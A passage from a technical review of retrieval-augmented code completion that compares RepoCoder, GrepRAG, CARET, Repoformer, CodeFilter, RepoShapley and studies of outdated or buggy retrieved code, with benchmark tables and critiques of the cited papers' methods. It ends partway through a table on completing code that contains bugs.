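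Baselines called "current file only" differ in how much of the file they include. In a pilot study, RepoBench tested Codex on first uses of an import in Python. Codex completed 7.30% of the targets correctly when given only the 30 lines above the cursor, 22.28% when the file's import statements were added, and 28.38% when the definitions of the imported code were added as well. The cross-file code therefore added 6 points to a prompt that already had the imports. Compared with the 30 lines alone, the full prompt gained 21 points, but 15 of those came from the import statements, which are in the current file. The pilot used older repositories that Codex may have seen in training, so its absolute scores could be too high.

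StarCoder is the exception in the table. On RepoBench, it did slightly better without retrieved code in Python, and StarCoderBase, used for Java, scored 2.3 points lower with retrieved code over all Java targets. RepoBench suggests that StarCoder may not have adapted to the pattern of cross-file prompts or may have had trouble with long ones. Length seems more likely, because on lines that used no other file, StarCoder scored 46.68% with up to 1,600 tokens of the current file but 44.93% with up to 6,400. Both prompts had the same ordinary arrangement and fitted into its window of about 8,000 tokens. On CrossCodeEval, the same model gained 6.9 points from at most 512 tokens of retrieved code. RepoBench also used a compressed form of StarCoder to save computation, which could have distorted the model's results.

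The later StarCoder2 models from the same project, described in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), beat StarCoderBase on an extended RepoBench at every size. Their training included repository-level data, but it also used a new dataset, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the repository-level training contributed.

In the Long Code Arena benchmark, CodeLlama-7B, an open code model, completed all kinds of lines more accurately when given project context. Bogomolov and colleagues filled the model's 16,000-token window with Python files from the same or nearby directories, with the nearest files last, and did not search for similar code. In medium-sized projects, exact match rose from 32% to 49% on lines that use the project's own code and from 37% to 43% on lines that use functions from the current file.

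More surprisingly, exact match in the larger projects rose from 39% to 55% on lines that use functions from the same commit. The snapshot does not contain the files that define these functions, so the model could not look them up. Some of the lines may also use older project code that the snapshot does contain, but much of the gain probably comes from retrieving similar code and examples of the project's naming habits.

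Another of their experiments is relevant to unfamiliar arrangements. It used perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid \text{everything before } y_i)\right).$$

A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction. The figures below are for CodeLlama-7B on medium-sized projects, with up to 12,000 tokens of Python code from other files.

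| Context from other files | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 1.849 |
| All files, in no particular order | 1.677 |
| The same, with each line deleted at a probability of one half | 1.670 |
| Nearest files closest to the cursor | 1.601 |
| The same, with each line deleted at a probability of one half | 1.636 |

Most of the benefit of cross-file context remained when half the lines were deleted, even though code like that is very unusual. Deleting lines did no harm when the files were in no particular order, perhaps because it made room for more files. It made completion slightly worse when the nearest files were placed closest to the cursor.

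### RepoCoder: searching again with a draft

RepoCoder adds the model's own draft to the search query. For lines and calls, the procedure is as follows:

1. The retriever searches with the last 20 lines above the cursor.
2. The model reads the retrieved chunks and the unfinished file and writes a draft of up to 100 tokens.
3. The software forms a new query from the last 10 lines above the cursor and the first 10 lines of the draft.
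4. The retriever searches again, and the new chunks replace the old ones in the prompt.
5. The model writes a new completion, which can be the final answer or the draft for another round.

Neither the model nor the retriever needs any training. Zhang and colleagues compared the results of up to four rounds against those of a single search that used the true continuation instead of the draft. They scored function bodies with unit tests and the other targets by exact match.

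| Model and targets | Current file | 1 search | 2 searches | 3 searches | 4 searches | True code in query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, lines | 40.56% | 55.31% | 56.81% | 57.00% | 56.63% | 57.75% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, calls | 34.06% | 47.69% | 49.19% | 49.44% | 49.56% | 50.13% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, function bodies | 23.32% | 38.34% | 42.63% | 41.82% | 42.36% | 42.63% |
| CodeGen-350M, lines | 29.56% | 41.88% | 43.06% | 43.94% | 43.06% | 45.19% |

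Most of the improvement comes from the first search. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a second search that uses the model's draft completion adds 1.5 points when completing lines and calls, and further searches barely change the scores. The draft helps more with function bodies, where the second search adds 4.3 points and scores as well as a search with the true code in the query. This makes sense because the code above a function body gives fewer hints about what comes next than the code above a single line. For short completions in an editor, the extra point or two may not justify running the model twice.

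CodeGen-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, completed lines slightly better with one search than the much larger GPT-3.5-turbo did without retrieval. For function bodies, a single search raised the share that passed their tests from 23% to 38%, so the gain goes beyond copying a project's naming and layout. The function sample is small, with 373 functions from six repositories.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at calls to functions that are called in some other file too. There were 1,046 such calls for GPT-3.5-turbo. When they put examples from those other files in the prompt, exact match was 55.54%, barely above the 55.07% that RepoCoder reached with two searches. The model therefore failed to reproduce about 44% of the calls even with an example of the right function in the prompt. Better retrieval of examples would not fix these failures, because some come from how the model uses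 the example and others are correct code that exact match rejects.

The gains tended to be larger in projects with more duplicated code. They were large in `diffusers`, which had the most duplicated lines, and smaller in `rl` and `vizier`, which had few. The relationship was loose, as two other repositories with similar amounts of duplication had different gains. Still, results from a few repetitive projects may not carry over to projects with little duplication.

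### Text similarity, dependency graphs and keyword search

Retrieval by text similarity is poor at finding definitions. In one RepoBench test, the retriever had to pick the definition needed for the next line from ten or more imported pieces of code. When that line was the first in a Python file to use the definition, a random choice was right 6.4% of the time, Jaccard similarity 10.0%, and UniXcoder 17.7%. UniXcoder is a small neural network used as an embedding retriever, which turns each piece of code into a list of numbers and looks for lists that are close to one another. A definition often has few words in common with the lines just before its first use, which makes the task hard for any method that compares whole passages.

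The differences between these retrievers shrink once a model writes the completion. In Ding and colleagues' tests with StarCoder on Python, exact match was 15.72% with BM25, 15.87% with UniXcoder and 16.47% with an embedding model from OpenAI. The OpenAI model had a clearer lead in C#, at 15.39% against 13.57% for BM25. Retrieved code can help even when it isn't the definition, for example by showing a similar call. In the RepoBench tests, Codex did slightly better on first uses in Python with a prompt full of UniXcoder's selections (32.12%) than with the correct definition alone (30.59%).

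Graph-based retrieval looks for context by following connections between pieces of code, such as which file imports which class or which statement uses a variable. A program first analyses the repository and records these connections in a graph. GraphCoder finds candidates by shared words and then ranks them partly by how well their structure matches the unfinished code. RepoFuse combines similar code with definitions that it reaches through imports. In the 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues, GraphCoder took about 91 seconds to index a repository of roughly 100,000 lines. Each edit to the code can make part of the graph obsolete.

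The paper's own method, GrepRAG, searches by keyword with ripgrep and needs no index. For each target, the language model writes about ten search commands. In a sample of these commands, 41% searched for a method name, 36% for a class name and 18% for a variable. Nearly a quarter used wildcards, so a search for the class `ConfigModel` would also find `DataConfigModel`. The software ranks the results and puts the top ten into the prompt, with the context limited to 4,096 tokens.

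Wang and colleagues ran this method and several others on CrossCodeEval with DeepSeek-V3.2-EXP, a large general-purpose model. The table also includes RLCoder, an embedding retriever trained to retrieve code that makes the correct completion more likely.

| Retrieval method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| None (current file only) | 15.57% | 22.49% |
| BM25 | 24.99% | 29.64% |
| GraphCoder | 19.44% | 25.20% |
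| RepoFuse | 27.50% | 38.62% |
| RLCoder | 36.59% | 39.46% |
| GrepRAG, basic version | 38.61% | 41.70% |
| GrepRAG, improved version | 42.29% | 43.15% |

Results were similar with a second model, Qwen3-Coder-Plus, where the improved version scored 44.62% on Python. The choice of retriever now matters far more than it did in the 2023 comparisons, where all the retrievers ranked whole passages by similarity. This benchmark suits GrepRAG because every target contains a name from another file, and a keyword search can often find the definition, as it did with the class `Deck`.

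The improved version adds the BM25 re-ranking and a step that merges overlapping search results into continuous blocks. For Python, re-ranking alone raised exact match from 38.61% to 39.12%, while merging alone raised it to 41.93%. Without merging, overlapping results filled the prompt with repeated lines and sometimes put the use of a variable before its definition. Part of the gain from merging may come from a more natural arrangement of the code, but merging also frees space for other code, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

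The scores for GraphCoder and RepoFuse in the CrossCodeEval table are reruns by a team with a competing method, and GraphCoder looks much better on other data. It scored 40.60% on calls to a repository's own code in larger Python projects, compared with 35.75% for the basic GrepRAG and 40.70% for the improved version. These tasks come from an updated RepoEval that GraphCoder's developers compiled. The CrossCodeEval results are therefore not enough to conclude that dependency graphs don't work.

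The methods also succeed on different targets. Of the 1,391 Python targets solved by at least one of the five retrieval systems in Wang and colleagues' Venn diagram, all five solved only 294, and the basic GrepRAG alone solved 161. For those 161, Wang and colleagues attribute the other systems' failures mostly to an initial search that missed the necessary code. But they define the necessary code as whatever GrepRAG retrieved, so a system that found a different useful passage would count as having missed it. The claim that each method solves targets the others miss is better supported. The basic GrepRAG failed on 362 Python targets that another system solved, often because common words brought in irrelevant code.

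Writing the search commands also takes time, and a large model can be too slow for use in an editor, so Wang and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to produce only the search terms. They also tried Claude Code, an agent that can explore a repository over many steps, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as its model. It scored lower than GrepRAG on random samples from both benchmarks and took an average of 98 seconds per completion. The prompt was a single sentence asking for the next line, so the result is weak evidence of what such agents can do on the longer tasks they are built for.

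*Completion by Comprehension* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses program analysis to describe the target's context at several levels. Within the function, it extracts the possible execution paths up to the cursor. Within the file and the project, it lists what the function uses and what is defined or imported but not yet used. An unused import is a good clue because programmers rarely import something they don't intend to use. The system filters this information, turns it into plain-language descriptions and puts them in the prompt with similar code. Zhao and colleagues report improvements in exact match of up to 20.2% on CrossCodeEval and RepoEval. Prompts that explain a program in prose are also unusual for a code model, but here too they evidently helped more than they hurt.

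### CARET: several attempts and a check against later code

Most of these systems retrieve once and accept the first completion. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CARET*, spend some extra computation on choosing the context and the answer, again without training the model:

1. The software prepares two alternative contexts, one by BM25 or a similar text search and one that mainly follows the flow of data between variables and definitions.
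2. The model writes several candidates from the context that usually works better on the benchmark. Random sampling makes the candidates differ.
3. If few of them agree, the model also samples from the other context, and the software continues with whichever set agrees more.
4. If nearly all candidates are the same, that answer wins. Otherwise the model scores each distinct candidate $\hat y$ by how probable it makes the code below the cursor, $P(\text{code below} \mid \text{code above}, \hat y)$, and the software combines this score with the number of votes.

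In one example, the most common candidate was `get_by_id(1)`, but the correct call was `get_by_id(order1.id)`. The code below the cursor contained `order1.id`, which raised the correct candidate's score above the others.

Agreement among samples was a good guide to whether the most common completion was correct. With DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, that completion was correct for 72% to 89% of targets when at least 90% of the samples agreed, but for only 2% to 8% when at most 20% did. A code editor could use this agreement to hold back doubtful suggestions.

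CARET improved exact match in all 18 combinations of six small models and three test sets, by 10.8 points on average over a single completion that takes the most probable token at each step. The average gain over a majority vote among ten samples was 5.3 points. It used only about 1.45 times the computation of one completion, because the model processes the long prompt once for all samples, but it took 1.3 to 2.9 times as long. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B reached 43.88% on RepoEval's lines and 47.74% on its calls. The test set for calls had only 687 of the original 1,600 targets, so that score is not comparable with Zhang and colleagues' results.

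Some of this gain comes from sampling and selection, which raised exact match on RepoEval's lines from 27.62% to 32.25% even without retrieved code. The selection step uses the code below the cursor, which the baseline prompts leave out. A fill-in-the-middle model would already have that code in its prompt, so it might gain less from CARET. The published comparison doesn't test this, because it uses left-to-right prompts for all six models.

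### Memorized code, valid alternatives and averages

A cut-off date protects a benchmark only until developers train new models. The RepoBench paper notes that RepoEval's repositories ended up in StarCoder's training data. CrossCodeEval's code has been public since 2023, and *Better Call Grep* acknowledges that DeepSeek-V3.2-EXP and Qwen3-Coder-Plus may have trained on it. The paper argues that its comparison between retrieval methods is still fair because every method used the same models. This argument holds if memorization affects all methods equally, but it might not, since a retrieved passage could help a model recall a file it has seen. Memorization cannot be very extensive, though, as DeepSeek-V3.2-EXP got 84% of the Python targets wrong with the current file alone.

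Exact match also rejects correct code. Zhang and colleagues read completions that had been counted as failures and found that many were correct, though they give no number. Some CrossCodeEval targets contain text that no one could guess, such as the printed message "Available scripts:". Ding and colleagues therefore also scored completions on their names alone. On this measure, retrieval raised GPT-3.5-turbo's Python score from 10.09% to 17.37%, a slightly larger gain than in exact match. Cross-file context thus helps with more than matching spacing or punctuation, but absolute scores on these benchmarks underestimate how often a completion would be usable.

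Average scores can rise even when the added code makes some completions worse. With code from the first search, GPT-3.5-turbo correctly completed 258 of RepoEval's calls that it had got wrong without retrieval, but it got 40 wrong that it had previously got right.

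## How often retrieved code helps, changes nothing or harms

A gain of a few points can mean that retrieved code fixed a few completions, or that it fixed many and broke nearly as many. Wu and colleagues compared results function by function to distinguish these cases. They took 455 function bodies from RepoEval (more than the 373 that Zhang and colleagues describe) and had each model write each one twice, once from the current file alone, including the code below the gap, and once with retrieved code added to that. They then ran the projects' unit tests on both versions.

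| Model | Current file only | With retrieved code | Newly passed | Newly failed | Same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 16B | 34.73% | 42.86% | 53 | 16 | 386 |
| StarCoderBase 1B | 22.20% | 25.71% | 32 | 16 | 407 |
| CodeGen-Mono 16B | 23.74% | 24.18% | 25 | 23 | 407 |
| CodeGen-Mono 2B | 30.55% | 32.51% | 37 | 18 | 400 |

Retrieved code fixed 53 of StarCoder's functions and broke 16, a net gain of 37. That is 8.13% of the 455 functions, which accounts for the whole rise in its score from 34.73% to 42.86%. CodeGen-Mono 16B barely improved on average, although 48 of its results changed. The last row contains a mistake, because a net gain of 19 functions would raise the score by 4.2 points, but the scores differ by only 2.0.

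StarCoder passed 158 of the functions without retrieved code. Adding retrieved code made 10% of those fail and 18% of the 297 failures pass. The result didn't change for the other 386 functions, of which 142 passed both times and 244 failed both times. Wu and colleagues looked through these cases and found that most of the completions were identical with and without retrieved code. One likely reason is that the prompt had room for only 512 tokens of retrieved code, about as much as one of the 50-line chunks they used for functions.

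### The harmed share depends on the metric

Wu and colleagues report that retrieved code helped in about 20% of cases, harmed about 20% and made no difference in the rest. They write that the pattern is the same for functions and for calls to a repository's own code, but in their table only 3.5% to 5.1% of function completions got worse. The 20% figure fits the calls, which they scored by edit similarity.

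Edit similarity is sensitive to any change in the text. If a retrieved chunk leads the model to write `camel_to_snake(text=name)` instead of `camel_to_snake(name)`, edit similarity and exact match both fall, although the code still works. If the model gets a call wrong both with and without the chunk, but in different ways, edit similarity may go up or down, while exact match and unit test results stay the same.

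Measured by exact match, retrieval spoiled only 40 of RepoEval's 1,600 calls for GPT-3.5-turbo, or 2.5%. The model and prompt differed from those behind the 20% figure, so the metric may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a claim that a fifth of retrievals do harm means little without the metric used to measure it.

The share of cases that retrieval helps varies less. To produce training data, Wu and colleagues ran StarCoderBase-1B with and without retrieved code on 360,000 targets from public Python repositories. Retrieved code raised edit similarity for 30% of the short code fragments and 35% of the function bodies. These percentages are probably too high, because half of the search queries contained the correct answer.

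### Learning when to skip retrieval

If most retrievals change nothing, a completion tool could save time by skipping them. Repoformer is a version of StarCoderBase that Wu and colleagues trained to predict when retrieval is worthwhile:

1. They labelled each of the 360,000 targets "retrieve" if the added code had raised edit similarity at all, and "skip" otherwise.
2. They trained the model to produce a special token at the end of the current file if the label was "retrieve", and to write the missing code from the matching prompt.
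3. In use, the software reads off the probability of that token and retrieves if it exceeds a threshold, usually 0.2.

With $d$ for the retrieval decision, $x$ for the current file and $y$ for the target, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log P(d \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x, \text{retrieved code if } d = \text{retrieve}).$$

The weight $\lambda$ was 1. Deciding whether to retrieve takes one pass through the model, which is less computation than the two main alternatives. The first is to retrieve anyway and discard the results if the best match is poor. In tests with StarCoder, this kept the full accuracy while using the retrieved code for at most 60% of targets, but it saved no time because the search had already run. The second is to write a draft and retrieve only if the model's confidence seems low, which worked badly for whole functions.

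The table shows Repoformer's results on calls. A cautious policy retrieves whenever the probability that the next token is "retrieve" is above the threshold, and a strict policy retrieves only if "retrieve" is the most likely next token.

| Size and policy | Targets with retrieval | Edit similarity | Waiting time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, always retrieve | 100% | 72.02 | |
| 1B, cautious | 61% | 72.72 | 28% |
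| 1B, strict | 18% | 71.04 | 69% |
| 3B, always retrieve | 100% | 74.66 | |
| 3B, cautious | 78% | 74.96 | 17% |
| 3B, strict | 19% | 73.60 | 46% |

The time savings assume that the server simultaneously starts deciding whether to retrieve code, generating a completion without retrieval and generating one with it, then discards the completion it doesn't need. This shortens the programmer's wait without necessarily reducing the server's work.

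Repoformer also beat StarCoderBase models of the same size that always retrieved. At 1 billion parameters, its exact match on lines was 54.40%, compared with 51.19%, and its unit-test pass rate on functions was 28.79%, compared with 25.71%. The gains over StarCoder at 16 billion parameters were smaller, at 0.5 and 1.3 points. Most of the improvement comes from the extra training rather than from skipping retrieval, because the trained model did nearly as well when it always retrieved.

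When Repoformer-1B skipped retrieval, retrieved code would not have improved the completion in about 80% of cases or more. But if retrieval helps only 20% to 35% of the time, a tool that skipped at random would be right 65% to 80% of the time. A test on code fragments from newer repositories gives better evidence that the model has learned when retrieval helps. Edit similarity was 66.22 with no retrieval, 69.95 with retrieval for every target, and 69.97 with Repoformer, which retrieved for 75% of targets. Skipping a random quarter of targets would have given about 69.0.

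The probabilities are roughly accurate for lines and calls, but not for functions scored by unit tests. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because they made the labels with edit similarity. A model trained on such labels learns to predict changes in text, which often don't affect whether the code works.

Repoformer-1B can also decide whether to retrieve code for another model. It cut the waiting time of six larger models, including ChatGPT, by 18% to 32%, with slightly higher edit similarity in every case. Retrieved code that is redundant for one model evidently tends to be redundant for others too.

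Deciding only whether to retrieve leaves out cases where one search fails but another would have succeeded. Wang and colleagues, who developed CARET, sampled ten completions per target with each of their two kinds of context. Each kind led to correct completions on some targets where the other did not. Choosing the better kind for each target would have raised exact match by up to 6.0 points over always using the kind that was better overall. As with the Codex oracle, this is an upper bound, and part of the gain comes from counting twenty attempts per target instead of ten.

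### Scoring one chunk at a time

Retrievers usually return about ten chunks, and a paired comparison can't tell which of them made the difference. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion*, scored each chunk separately by how much it changed the probability of the correct code. Let $L(y \mid x)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the target $y$ after the prompt $x$. The score of a chunk $c$ is then

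$$S(c) = \frac{L(y \mid x, c) - L(y \mid x)}{|L(y \mid x)|}.$$

Li and colleagues call a chunk positive if it scores above +10%, negative if it scores below −5% and neutral in between. These labels make sense only if the formula for the score has an absolute value in the denominator, which is missing from the paper. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so the formula as printed would give a useful chunk a negative score and a harmful one a positive score.

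As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model gives the call `camel_to_snake(name)` a log-probability of −4.0 from the current file, or a probability of 1.8%.

| Chunk added to the prompt | Log-probability of the target | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current definition of `CaseConverter` | −3.0 | +25% | positive |
| Unrelated logging code | −4.1 | −2.5% | neutral |
| Old definition with the old method name | −4.3 | −7.5% | negative |

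Because the score is relative, even tiny changes in probability count when the target is easy to predict. If a chunk lowers the target's probability from 90.5% to 89.9%, it scores −6% and counts as harmful, although the completion would almost certainly stay the same.

Li and colleagues used StarCoderBase-3B to score the ten best-matching chunks for each call in RepoEval. Only 15% of the chunks were helpful, and 5.6% were harmful. About half of the calls had at least one helpful chunk, usually just one or two. Harmful chunks affected 19.81% of the calls by one count in the paper and 17.8% (285 of 1,600) by another. The team then removed chunks according to their labels and ran the model again.

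| Chunks in the prompt | Exact match |
|---|---|
| All ten | 47.27% |
| All except the neutral ones | 47.02% |
| Only the helpful ones | 49.47% |
| All except the harmful ones | 49.96% |

Nearly eight of every ten chunks were neutral, and removing them changed the score by a quarter of a point. This agrees with the small average loss that random context caused for Codex. The harmful chunks were far fewer but had a larger effect. The model scored 39.09% without any retrieved code, and retrieval raised that by 8.2 points with the harmful chunks included and 10.9 points with them removed. No real tool could filter this way, because identifying the harmful chunks requires the correct answer.

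Harmful chunks appeared mainly on difficult targets. With only the current file, StarCoderBase-7B had an exact match rate of 11.02% on calls with at least one harmful chunk, compared with 40.71% over all calls. Adding all ten chunks changed the 11.02% only to 10.63%. Harmful chunks therefore seem to reduce accuracy mainly by cancelling the benefit of other chunks, rather than by making correct completions wrong.

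CodeFilter, the paper's system, is a model trained on 400,000 labelled chunks to predict the labels without access to the answer. It processes the retrieved chunks one by one, keeps those it predicts will help, and stops when it predicts that the context is sufficient. With StarCoderBase-3B, it reached 50.59% on the calls. Filtering with the true labels reached only 49.96%, so some of CodeFilter's gain must come from the additional training.

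Li and colleagues better isolated the filter's effect in another experiment, where they gave the chunks selected by the 3B model to eight other models that they had not trained on the task. Exact match on calls rose by 0.2 to 4.1 points, even though the filter had removed most of the retrieved text. GPT-3.5-turbo gained 2.1 points, while DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the eight, gained only 0.15.

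Reading chunks one at a time made generation 23% to 51% slower, but the system searched less often. The time for a call fell from 3.4 to 1.8 seconds with a single retrieval process, but by only 0.2 seconds with eight. All these experiments used Python.

### Chunks that help only together

Scoring each chunk separately can miss chunks that are useful only together. Suppose a programmer has typed `job.store.` and the original code continues with `push_item(order)`. Chunk A contains the class `Job`, which sets `store` to an `OrderStore`, but it doesn't contain the method's name. Chunk B contains the class `OrderStore` with its method `push_item`, but nothing that connects the method with `job.store`.

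Huo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *REPOSHAPLEY*, approach this problem with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the members of a group. It averages what a member adds over all orders in which the group could form. Let $v(S)$ be the gain in the target's average log-probability per token when the set of chunks $S$ is in the prompt. For two chunks, the value of A is

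$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{A\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\})\big].$$

Suppose the gain is 0 with A alone, 0.1 with B alone and 0.7 with both. A adds 0 on its own and 0.6 when B is already present, so $\phi_A$ is the average, 0.3. B adds 0.1 on its own and 0.7 when A is already present, so $\phi_B$ is 0.4. These sum to the joint gain of 0.7. CodeFilter's labelling would give A a score of zero and mark it neutral, and a model trained on such labels would learn to drop it.

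Ten chunks form 1,024 possible sets, and running the model on all of them for every training example would take too long. Huo and colleagues therefore replace $v$ with a formula that needs only each chunk's gain on its own, $\Delta_i = v(\{i\})$:

$$\tilde v(S) = \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i\Big) - \sigma(0).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, and $\beta$ is 1. The flattening represents redundancy, since another helpful chunk adds little once the sum is large. But the formula can't represent the pair in the example. A's gain on its own is 0, so adding A never changes the sum and its Shapley value is 0. More generally, the sigmoid always rises with the sum, so ranking chunks by Shapley value gives the same order as ranking them by their gains on their own.

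The method can detect true joint effects between chunks only in the next step, when the frozen model writes trial completions with a limited selection of chunk sets. These include pairs of the three chunks with the highest single gains, and all three together. The set that gives the completion closest to the original becomes the training label. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that chunks that are weak on their own can still be missed. When they left out the trial completions, the trained model's exact match on lines fell from 61.34% to 38.50%, far below what untrained StarCoderBase-1B reached with all ten chunks.

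Huo and colleagues trained all three filtering systems themselves, starting from StarCoderBase-1B. The first two rows are for the model without this training, and the scores are exact match on RepoEval.

| Method | Lines | Calls | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current file only | 43.14% | 38.03% | |
| All ten chunks | 52.27% | 44.18% | |
| Repoformer | 54.71% | 45.73% | 0.66 s |
| CodeFilter | 57.19% | 48.37% | 0.95 s |
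| RepoShapley | 61.34% | 53.62% | 1.05 s |

RepoShapley led by 4 to 5 points. On calls, about a quarter of the chunks it kept came from the lower part of the retriever's ranking. This is consistent with it recovering useful code that a similarity search undervalues, but neither this result nor the paper's worked example establishes that the chunks worked only in combination. In the example, the missing line is a call to `add_event_end`, a method that the current file defines. The model wrote redundant date-parsing code when it had all ten chunks, and the correct call when it had three related ones.

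Filtering also helped larger models that had no training on such prompts. When RepoShapley chose the chunks, exact match on calls rose from 55.94% to 60.19% for GPT-5 and from 57.56% to 61.74% for Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025. Poorly chosen context therefore hurt even these more capable models. However, RepoShapley did worse than a prompt with all ten chunks in about 8% of RepoEval cases.

### Compressing retrieved code

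Another approach keeps the retrieved code but weakens its influence. In *Hierarchical Embedding Fusion for Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Sorokin, Sedykh and Malykh (2026) compute in advance a vector, a long list of numbers, for every chunk of a repository. A small model merges these vectors step by step into vectors for files, folders and the whole repository. For each completion, the software retrieves 32 vectors and puts them in front of the code as if they were tokens, instead of thousands of tokens of raw text.

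To test this on bad retrievals, the team selected cases in which every retrieved chunk made the correct code less likely. They scored the completions with CodeBLEU, a text-overlap measure for code that also compares syntax and data flow.

| Prompt | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|
| Current file, untrained model | 18.10 |
| Current file and 4,000 tokens of raw chunks, untrained model | 14.40 |
| Current file and fused vectors, trained model | 16.70 |

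Raw chunks lowered the model's score by 3.7 points, while the system with fused vectors scored 1.4 points below the starting score. But that system's code model had received extra training, which may have improved its completions whatever the context. Without a score for the trained model on the current file alone, it is unclear how much harm the vectors did.

Compression also removes detail that completion needs. Sorokin and colleagues found that many errors were invented names, because the vectors don't preserve the exact spelling of rare identifiers. Adding up to 64 tokens of names from the repository raised CodeBLEU on their validation data from 38.35 to 42.80. On RepoEval's line completion task, their system matched 42.7% of lines exactly and took 0.68 seconds, while a similar model without retrieval matched 28.4%. GraphCoder matched 48.7% with a much larger model, but took 17.5 seconds.

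### Harmful chunks and unfamiliar chunks

The score can show that a chunk lowered the probability of the correct code, but it doesn't show why or measure how unlike the training data the chunk was. In Li and colleagues' example, the model has to write a test for the class `WildFunction` in SymPy, a mathematics library. CodeFilter kept the documentation of that class and rejected a test of number intervals as harmful. The interval test is ordinary Python from the same project. Li and colleagues think it misled the model, although they did not test the effect of removing that chunk alone.

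Li and colleagues' measurements are also evidence against unfamiliar format as the main cause of harm. Every chunk had the same format, a file path above a fragment of code, yet 15% of the chunks helped and 5.6% did harm. If the format had done much damage, the neutral chunks should have been harmful too. Unfamiliar content could still be a cause, because they did not check whether the model had seen the harmful chunks in training.

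Misleading content is another possible cause. Outdated snippets, the subject of *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026), are the clearest case because, unlike chunks that are merely irrelevant, they can supply a wrong answer.

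## Changing the context on purpose: outdated, buggy and irrelevant code

Li and colleagues could measure which chunks lowered the probability of the correct code, but those chunks differed from the helpful ones in many ways. Researchers can isolate the cause experimentally by changing one property of a piece of context, such as its age or whether it includes a safety check, and keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

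### An outdated function signature

*When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* varies the age of the code in the context. The researchers searched the history of five Python projects (`click`, `flask`, `httpx`, `requests` and `rich`) for commits that changed a function's signature, meaning its name and parameters. They kept 17 such changes, 13 of which added or removed a single parameter. The outdated version of each function is only one commit older than the current one.

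In `click`, for example, `_nullpager(stream, generator, color)` became `_nullpager(stream, color)`. The models in the study were prompted to complete a small wrapper function, which begins with `def invoke_target(stream, color, generator):`, by calling the function in the retrieved code. When the retrieved code was the old definition, both models wrote a call with three arguments, which crashes in the current version of the project.

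The prompts contained no dates, commit numbers or indication of which version was current. In earlier trials, strong models had ignored outdated code if the task named the required version. The researchers also discarded a complete first run because the labels on the retrieved snippets gave clues to their age.

They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open code model, and gpt-4.1-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, with five kinds of context. The table shows how many completions out of 17 matched the outdated signature and how many matched the current one. Some matched neither.

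| Retrieved code | Qwen, outdated call | Qwen, current call | gpt-4.1-mini, outdated call | gpt-4.1-mini, current call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 0 | 17 | 0 | 15 |
| Outdated version | 15 | 0 | 13 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Current, then outdated | 4 | not given | 5 | not given |
| Outdated, then current | 4 | not given | 5 | not given |

Of the 28 outdated calls in the second row, 22 left out a new argument and five kept an obsolete one. In the one remaining case, Qwen wrote its own copy of the old function and called that.

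The number of correct completions was at most one, both with the outdated code and without any retrieved code. This is unsurprising, since the rest of a prompt like the `_nullpager` one doesn't give the function's name. But the kind of error changed. Without retrieved code, the models mostly wrote something that matched neither version, whereas with the outdated code they wrote a plausible call to a real function, which a programmer is more likely to accept.

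In one case, the outdated code clearly made things worse. Both models could write the current call to `Session.get` in `requests` without help, probably because the function is so common. When given the old signature, Qwen wrote the outdated call instead.

Adding the current version cut the rate of outdated calls from 88.2% to 23.5% for Qwen and from 76.5% to 29.4% for gpt-4.1-mini. The order of the two versions did not change these rates, although it changed which cases failed for Qwen. Choosing between the versions at random would give the outdated call about half the time, and the wrapper may be part of the reason both models did better than that. The `_nullpager` wrapper has a `generator` parameter that only the old version uses, and Qwen made the outdated call there in both orders. If the other wrappers also list every parameter of either version, they point to the longer signature,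 which was usually the current one, and a real editing session may not contain such a hint.

The effect is too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain. With 17 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of outdated calls runs from 66% to 97% for Qwen and from 53% to 90% for gpt-4.1-mini. The 17 cases exclude two in which Qwen failed even with the current signature. With those included, Qwen made the outdated call in 15 of 19 cases, or 79%. The researchers scored completions by matching text patterns, not by running tests, so they may have misjudged some unusually written calls.

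The task also makes the mistake hard to avoid, because it consists of a single call and the model is given only the old definition. A careful programmer with the same information would have made the same mistake. In a real file, other calls to the function might show the new signature. The researchers therefore treat the result as an upper limit on the harm, and they did not measure how often real retrievers return outdated code. Neither model was close to the best of 2026, but a stronger model given only the old signature would have had the same trouble.

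### Bugs in the prompt

In OpenAI's 2021 experiment, buggy examples in the prompt led Codex to write worse code, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The Codex team argued that the model was capable of better work, since it wrote better code after clean examples. They called this misalignment because the user wants correct code and the model can write it, but it instead continues the prompt in the way its training data makes likely. They expected the problem to persist in larger models and perhaps get worse.

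A bug can also be in the unfinished program itself. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tests this with two sets of programs. The first takes correct solutions to short Python exercises, reverses one operator in the first part, for example by changing `+` to `-`, and has the model write the rest. The second uses real mistakes from programming contests, where the same person submitted a rejected solution and later an accepted one. The table shows how often the finished program passed its tests.

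| Test set | Model | Correct beginning | Beginning with a bug | Beginning removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed operators | CodeGen-2B | 54.9% | 3.1% | 9.3% |
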